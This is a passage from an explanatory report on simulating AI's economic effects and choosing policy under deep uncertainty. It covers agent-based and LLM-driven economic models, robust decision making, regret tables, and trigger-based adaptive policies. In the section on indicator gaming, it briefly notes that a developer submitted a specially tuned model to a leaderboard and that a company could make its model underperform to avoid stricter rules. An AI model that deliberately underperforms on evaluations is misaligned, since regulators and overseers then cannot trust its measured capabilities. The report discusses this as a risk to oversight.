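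Wossnig lists the model's limits. The share of tasks that machines do rises on a schedule fixed in advance, so the model cannot predict the speed of automation. The simulated economy always produces as much as it can, which rules out a recession caused by laid-off workers spending less. The model has no banks, loans, asset markets or regions, and only two broad kinds of work. Most behaviour follows fixed rules even when taxes change, and nobody invests or saves in anticipation of what AI will do. Wossnig has not yet calibrated the results on AI profits and ownership to outside data, such as AI companies' profit margins.

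Supporters of agent-based models usually promise to add banks, recessions and competition between different firms, but this model has none of them. Readers can therefore infer little about what a model contains from the label "agent-based". Wossnig advises readers to rely on the ranking of taxes and to treat the amounts as illustrations. The unemployment rate of 10 to 20 percent is one of the least reliable results because it depends heavily on an assumption about how many displaced workers end up without a job.

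### Language models as actors

Some researchers have replaced fixed rules with language models. In *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave each of 100 simulated people a name, an age, an occupation and an income. At every step, a language model received this profile, a summary of the person's recent experiences and economic news, and output how willing the person was to spend and work. The program added up these outputs to produce the next step's economic news.

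Chen and Chen scored the simulation on how closely its ups and downs resembled real ones and how often it correctly timed booms and recessions. With yearly steps, it got 71 percent of the turning points right, compared with 49 percent for actors with complex fixed rules and 55 percent for actors that learned by trial and error. Chen and Chen did not compare it with an aggregate model or even a simple statistical rule.

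The scores may also be partly due to memorization. Language models are trained on accounts of past recessions, and Chen and Chen use this knowledge to make the simulated people cautious when similar signs appear. A simulation could get the date of the 2008 recession right because the date is in the language model's training text. A convincing test would use only events that happened after the model's training ended. It would also be hard to learn from history how people will react to mass automation, since no text describes it happening.

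Token use limits the number of time steps more than the number of simulated people. Simulating 100 people used 168 million tokens (pieces of text) with daily steps and about 2 million with yearly steps. Increasing the number of people from 100 to 1,000 raised the realism score only from 81.5 to 82.5 percent.

Another approach is to learn the rules from data on real households. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, trained simulated households to imitate the spending and working hours in survey records. The model's forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. Such totals change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast. Even the one-line rule for Austria had a typical error of 1.3 percent after a year, over a more volatile period. Mi and colleagues found abrupt turns, such as the 2020 pandemic, harder to predict.

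The language model's only role was to choose tax policies. When it could test policies in the simulation first, simulated GDP in 2025 was about 9 percent higher than when it chose directly, or 10 percent higher if there was an epidemic. If the simulated households react to taxes differently from real ones, the policy that scored best could work badly in the real economy.

### Behaviour that AI may change

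The Lucas critique applies to agents' rules of thumb as much as to the equations it originally targeted. A household that spends 94 percent of its income today may save far more once its members expect AI to take their jobs. Movement between occupations could change too. People rarely moved from bookkeeping to electrical work between 2010 and 2017, but more would try if office jobs disappeared, and AI tutors might make retraining quicker. Bookkeepers could no longer move into payroll work if AI took over both.

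Modellers can update the agents' rules as new data arrive and run a simulation with several sets of rules to see whether the results change. A ministry could reasonably act on a result that holds whether households save 5 or 20 percent of their income.

None of these studies shows an agent-based model outperforming an aggregate one on a question about AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared their model with a version of itself in which workers could move freely, not with later job losses. Wossnig did not test the model against an aggregate alternative. The Austrian test did compare the two kinds of model, but on ordinary growth, and neither did better than the other.

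Researchers could now compare the two kinds of model fairly by giving both the same data on AI use up to the end of 2023 and having them predict employment by occupation for the next two years. Call-centre figures and American payroll records already contain many of the actual results. The occupational map should do best at predicting where people go after losing a job. If it did no better than assuming that they move as they did before 2023, a ministry could use that simpler assumption instead.

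## Choosing policies without a single forecast

A simulation can produce thousands of possible futures, but an official still has to choose a policy before knowing which will happen. Robust decision making is a method for choosing under deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities. Analysts test each policy across many scenarios and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. RAND researchers developed the method around 2000, and American water planners have since used it. Max Reddel and others think it would suit AI policy, although nobody appears to have published a full application.

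### How the method works

The method grew out of an argument about war simulations. In April 1982 a British fleet set out on a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied. RAND researchers who distrusted their colleagues' combat models challenged them to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how that insight was useful. One answer is that a model too crude to predict a battle may still help a commander choose a fleet that would cope with most plausible battles.

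Analysts begin with four lists. A labour ministry preparing for AI might write down:

- **uncertainties** it can't control, such as how fast firms adopt AI;
- **policy levers**, such as the number of retraining places;
- **relations**, meaning the model that links the uncertainties and levers to results;
- **measures of success**, such as unemployment and the cost to the budget.

Analysts then simulate each policy in many scenarios, each a different combination of values for the uncertainties. With 16 uncertainties and only three possible values for each, there are 43 million combinations, so analysts usually run a sample spread across the whole range.

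The next step is to find where a policy fails. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of water supply in southern California with 16 uncertainties, 24 possible plans and 500 sampled scenarios. The analysts started with the plan that looked best under the state's forecast of demand. They counted it as failing in any scenario where it cost more than another plan by over a set amount.

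An algorithm then searched for simple descriptions of the failures and produced several sets, from which the analysts chose two groups of scenarios. The plan led to too much supply in one group and too little in the other. Three of the 16 uncertainties were enough to define both groups, which together contained 75 percent of the failures. The descriptions were rough, since the plan still succeeded in nearly 40 percent of the scenarios in each group, but two short descriptions are more useful to a water manager than 500 separate results.

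Finally, the analysts revise the policy to deal with its failures and run the simulations again. The revised policy might be to build some of the supply now and the rest only if demand grows quickly.

Starting from one plan can bias the analysis, because the groups of scenarios show what matters for that plan and may reveal little about the alternatives. Helgeson replies that analysts can repeat the process with a different starting plan each time. This helps but leaves officials with several descriptions of the same problem and no rule for combining them.

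### An application to climate policy

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used the method to study whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still uses the example to demonstrate the method. A subsidy is most useful when firms would adopt the technology too slowly under the tax alone. That can happen when every firm waits to learn from the others, or when a technology becomes cheap only after many firms have bought it.

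Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model with 30 uncertain inputs, in which firms choose between energy technologies and learn about them from one another. A search algorithm picked 1,611 very different combinations of input values that all reproduced the history of growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Yet the emissions they projected for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the model to historical data did little to narrow the range of projections.

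The four policies were a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. Doing nothing and using a subsidy alone consistently did worse than the other two. Robalino and Lempert compared the remaining policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario. The tax alone did best when new technology spread easily and climate damage was low, and the combination generally did best otherwise. The combination had little regret even where the tax alone did better, while the tax alone had high regret where it was the worse choice.

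They reached this result without having to agree on probabilities, by drawing a map of which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for high climate damage and one for serious obstacles to new technology. According to Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, the map favours the combination when both probabilities are moderate or large. Two officials who disagree about the climate can find their own positions on such a map and may find they want the same policy.

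Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search the inputs they had not examined closely for scenarios that would overturn the conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

However, the analysts had limited the spread of every technology to the fastest rate seen in the past. Similar limits led energy modellers to underestimate solar power. Searching more scenarios can't reveal a failure that occurs only in futures the analysts have ruled out.

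### Regret in an invented example

The table below gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for a labour ministry under the Anthropic Institute's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The ministry can wait, start a programme of fixed size, or start a small programme that expands when a chosen indicator passes a threshold. The last two columns give the expected cost under two sets of probabilities for the three scenarios.

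| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret | Expected cost at 90, 9 and 1% | Expected cost at 80, 15 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 400 | 280 | 9.4 | 29 |
| Fixed programme | 20 | 30 | 250 | 130 | 23.2 | 33 |
| Triggered programme | 10 | 40 | 120 | 10 | 13.8 | 20 |

In the extreme scenario, waiting costs 400 and the triggered programme, the cheapest policy, costs 120, so the regret of waiting is 280. In the other scenarios, the triggered programme is not the cheapest, but it costs at most 10 more than the policy that is. A ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret would choose the triggered programme.

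Choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost gives a less stable answer. Waiting is cheapest with the first set of probabilities and the triggered programme is cheapest with the second, although both sets make the modest scenario by far the most likely. If the substantial scenario has a 9 percent chance, the triggered programme becomes cheaper than waiting once the extreme scenario's chance exceeds about 2.5 percent. The choice can therefore depend on whether that chance is 1 percent or 3, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented economic change that precisely.

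Under another rule, satisficing, the ministry sets a standard for what is good enough and prefers the policy that meets it in the most scenarios. If it can afford any cost up to 150, the triggered programme is acceptable in all three scenarios and the others in only two. If the limit is 100, each policy is acceptable in two scenarios, so the policies tie.

### Keeping several aims apart

The example reduces everything to dollars, but a ministry may also care about unemployment, and people disagree about how many dollars a job is worth. Analysts can keep the two aims separate by removing only those policies that another policy beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto-optimal. The figures below are also invented.

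| Policy | Yearly cost | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | $0 | 500,000 |
| Wage insurance | $6 billion | 300,000 |
| Retraining | $8 billion | 350,000 |
| Both | $14 billion | 180,000 |

We can rule out retraining alone, because wage insurance costs less and leaves fewer people unemployed. Choosing among the other three options depends on how much it is worth to keep someone out of long-term unemployment. In the table, moving from no programme to wage insurance costs $30,000 a year for each person kept out of long-term unemployment. Adding retraining to wage insurance costs about $67,000 for each additional person. A minister can decide whether these amounts are worth paying without first agreeing to a general formula for welfare.

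The list gets less useful as the number of aims grows. If retrained workers eventually earned more than people who received wage insurance, adding a third column for earnings would put retraining back on the list. With ten aims, almost every policy is best at something, so the analysts can rule out very few.

### Reddel's proposal for AI

Reddel's 2023 proposal for AI governance combines these ideas with an agent-based model. The simulated actors would include AI developers, governments, civil society organisations and users, each with its own aims and rules of behaviour. The policy options might include transparency rules and funding for safety research.

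A computer would first search for combinations of uncertainties that lead to very bad results, and the analysts would select a few that differ from one another. For each of these, an evolutionary algorithm would generate many policies at random, keep the best, combine and alter them, and repeat the selection and alteration many times. This would produce a list of Pareto-optimal policies rather than a single best one. The analysts would then test those policies in tens of thousands of other scenarios and discard any that did well only in the scenarios used to design them.

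This sequence guards against the habit of designing a policy for the most likely future and only later checking how it would fare in bad ones. But Reddel only sketched how it would apply to two problems, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk from AI, and he called the sketches very rough and preliminary. He also warned that such models are hard to validate, that officials may find the results overwhelming, and that the computation could take weeks or years.

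The hardest part would be the relations. Suppose a model assumes that doubling the funding for safety research halves the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether that is true, and running the model ten thousand times with different growth rates would not test it. Analysts would have to vary the assumption itself and include versions in which the funding achieves nothing. An evolutionary algorithm makes errors in a model more dangerous, because it will find policies that score well only due to those errors.

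No one appears to have fully applied the approach to AI governance by December 2026, though some work uses parts of it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses four intermediate scenarios to examine how the cost of AI accidents and other risks could affect a country's net benefit from AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a rule for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. In simulations, the rule reduced the system's authority when its evidence got worse and could restore it when the evidence improved. But the rule works by updating probabilities, so it is closer to standard decision theory than to robust decision making.

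A first application could be much smaller than Reddel's. Analysts could run the Anthropic Institute's model with thousands of combinations of inputs instead of three. They would probably find the worrying case, now mentioned only in a footnote, where GDP rises but total labour income falls.

### Policies that change on a signal

The triggered programme in the invented example is an adaptive policy, meaning it has rules for changing as people learn more. Robalino and Lempert's policies were adaptive too. Their carbon tax rose every year but returned to its starting level in a recession, and their subsidy ended once a technology had succeeded or clearly failed in the market.

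Helgeson describes how planners might do this for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, which wants to keep its share of European air traffic without making life worse for its neighbours. A new runway will certainly make noise, so the plan pays for insulation from the start. The airline KLM might move its hub to Paris, so the airport attracts other airlines in advance. If emissions from planes using the airport rise by more than 10 percent, landing fees go up for dirtier planes. The planners choose the response before it is needed, when they have time to think and nobody yet knows who will have to pay.

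Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI, with concrete triggers for reconsidering plans. Two of their examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. If either happens, they say, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off.

The first of these triggers may be close. METR's time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026. It would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about October 2027 if it doubled every seven. The trigger would come later if a government required 80 percent success instead of METR's 50, so the government needs to settle the definition before the result arrives.

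The right signal to act on also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security agencies respond when a dangerous capability first appears in testing, because waiting until a product is on sale may be too late. They recommend that governments fund research and train specialists continuously, regardless of the forecasts. Governments can adjust labour policy in response to observed job losses and wage changes, but only if they have already built the means to do so, because retraining capacity and benefits that workers can carry from job to job take years to set up.

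They also suggest tracking several indicators that bear on experts' disagreements. Scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems would help show whether current methods can go much further, and the share of AI research done by AI would help show whether progress is about to speed up. They say yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

Yet Sarma and colleagues advise against letting indicators trigger policy responses automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none by itself changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

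This seems right for large and unusual measures, such as restricting a new model, but less convincing for payments to people who lose their jobs. Unemployment insurance already pays out without a new political decision each time, and a government can easily scale back an extended version after a false alarm. If every trigger only starts a review, the response may come no sooner than it would without one.

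### Late signals, gaming and irreversible harm

The triggered programme looks good in the invented example partly because its trigger works in time. If the signal came late, the programme might cost 300 in the extreme scenario instead of 120. The fixed programme would then be the cheapest policy in that scenario, so its largest regret would fall to 20, while the triggered programme's would rise to 50. A ministry that wanted to minimise its largest regret should then choose the fixed programme. With the second set of probabilities, the triggered programme's expected cost would rise from 20 to 29, the same as waiting.

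Late signals are a danger with AI. In the Institute's extreme scenario, AI's share of all work jumps during 2029. A retraining programme that takes two years to build would open after the jump if work on it began at the start of that year. An earlier indicator, such as the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, would give more time but also more false alarms, since firms hire fewer young people in ordinary recessions too. The ministry can reduce the problem by preparing the slow parts in advance, such as payment systems and contracts with colleges, so that only the spending depends on the trigger.

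People can also manipulate an indicator once something depends on it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a company that faced stricter rules above a certain score would have a reason to submit a weaker version or make its model underperform. Governments depend even more on the companies for data on the share of AI research done by AI, because only the companies have the internal records.

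Independent testers with secret, frequently changed questions would make gaming harder, and so would using several indicators from different sources. But the government would then have to decide how many indicators must move before it acts. Governments may also ignore a trigger when acting on it becomes expensive. Robalino and Lempert did not examine how one legislature could ensure that the next follows the plan.

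Adaptive policies are least suitable for irreversible harm, because they rely on correcting mistakes after the fact. A government can expand a retraining programme that turns out to be too small, but it can't recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it, or undo a pandemic that somebody started with the model's help. For such risks, the trigger for action has to come before the harm, which means testing a model before its release and acting on warning signs that may turn out to be false.

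That argument also has limits because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from competitors and delay defences against the same threats. A ministry therefore has to include the harm from overreacting in its measures of success, or the strictest policy will always come out best in the simulations.

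### The dispute with expected-utility theory

Under expected-utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the best average result, weighting each result by its probability. Its supporters think a person can always assign probabilities, even if only as rough guesses. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and then maximise expected value.

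The usual reply is that a policy can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another that fits the evidence equally well. In the invented example, an official who trusts the first set waits, expecting to save 4.4 compared with the triggered programme. If the second set is right, the official should have expected to lose 9.

But expected-utility theory can deal with that doubt. An official who gives each set of probabilities a weight of one half in effect believes that the extreme scenario has a 3 percent chance. The expected costs are then 19.2 for waiting, 28.1 for the fixed programme and 16.9 for the triggered one, so the official chooses the triggered programme. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this argument to the statistician Leonard Savage and take it seriously. If robust decision making means counting how many of the plausible probability estimates favour a policy, it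 seems to rely on probabilities of probabilities. Those would combine into the single estimate that its supporters say nobody can make.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. Some philosophers hold that weak evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 percent, and that no single number in the range is correct. If they are right, measuring how much of the range favours a policy is different from estimating the chance that a number is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure this will persuade people, partly because supporters of robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

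#### Hidden weights in the choice of scenarios

The answer does not work when analysts count scenarios instead of probability estimates. Exactly one scenario will come true, so counting each one once looks very much like giving them all the same probability. The result can also depend on a choice that seems technical.

Suppose AI takes over a certain kind of office work at a steady pace, finishing in 5 to 25 years, and a retraining programme fails if the work is taken over in less than 10 years. If analysts spread their scenarios evenly over the number of years, the programme fails in 25 percent of them. If they spread them evenly over the pace, from 4 to 20 percent of the work a year, it fails in about 62 percent. The model and the range of futures are the same in both cases.

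A reader of Reddel's post *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* objected that the choice of scenarios is arbitrary. Reddel accepted the objection as justified, and replied that there are methods for selecting relevant scenarios and that concentrating on wildly unrealistic ones would be counterproductive. Those methods can spread scenarios widely, but they can't show that the spread matches the scenarios' actual probabilities.

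A better defence is to avoid counting scenarios. Analysts can report that the programme fails if the work disappears within 10 years and let readers judge how likely that is, as Robalino and Lempert did with their map. Looking only at the largest regret also avoids counting, but the result then depends heavily on the most extreme scenario on the list, so somebody still has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to include.

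#### Regret depends on the list of options

Suppose the ministry considers only the modest and substantial scenarios. The largest regret is 30 for waiting, 20 for the fixed programme and 10 for the triggered one, so the ministry chooses the triggered programme. Then somebody proposes an emergency scheme that would cost 100 in the modest scenario but only 5 in the substantial one. This raises the largest regret to 35 for the triggered programme and 25 for the fixed one. The ministry rejects the emergency scheme, which has a regret of 100, but now prefers the fixed programme to the triggered one, even though the costs of both are the same as before.

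Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which adding a candidate who can't win changes the winner. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. If 60 percent of voters prefer a combined climate policy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot contains two slightly different combined policies, each may get 30 percent, and the tax wins. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable prevents this, as long as their standard doesn't depend on which other policies are on the ballot.

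They therefore recommend satisficing with a fixed standard instead of regret. If the ministry accepts any cost up to 50, both programmes pass in the modest and substantial scenarios, and the emergency scheme does not change that. A fixed standard also handles catastrophes better. If every available policy led to human extinction, each would have zero regret even though the outcome would be unacceptable.

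Lempert and his co-authors have defended regret by arguing that officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Regret also helps when conditions vary so much that no single standard suits every scenario. For example, a cost of 120 may be a failure in the modest scenario and a great success in the extreme one. Analysts could report both measures, and if the two rank the policies differently, officials should learn why before choosing.

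Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the matter. They point out that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best system, and that other systems need no standard of acceptability. Researchers have also studied how people use the tools of robust decision making, but there is little evidence about long-run results because the policies chosen with these tools are too recent to judge over several decades.

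The choice between these rules probably matters less for AI policy than what analysts put into the model. Ten thousand runs of the NAFTA models would have shown no lasting damage to factory towns, whichever rule analysts applied, because those models assumed that displaced workers find new jobs.
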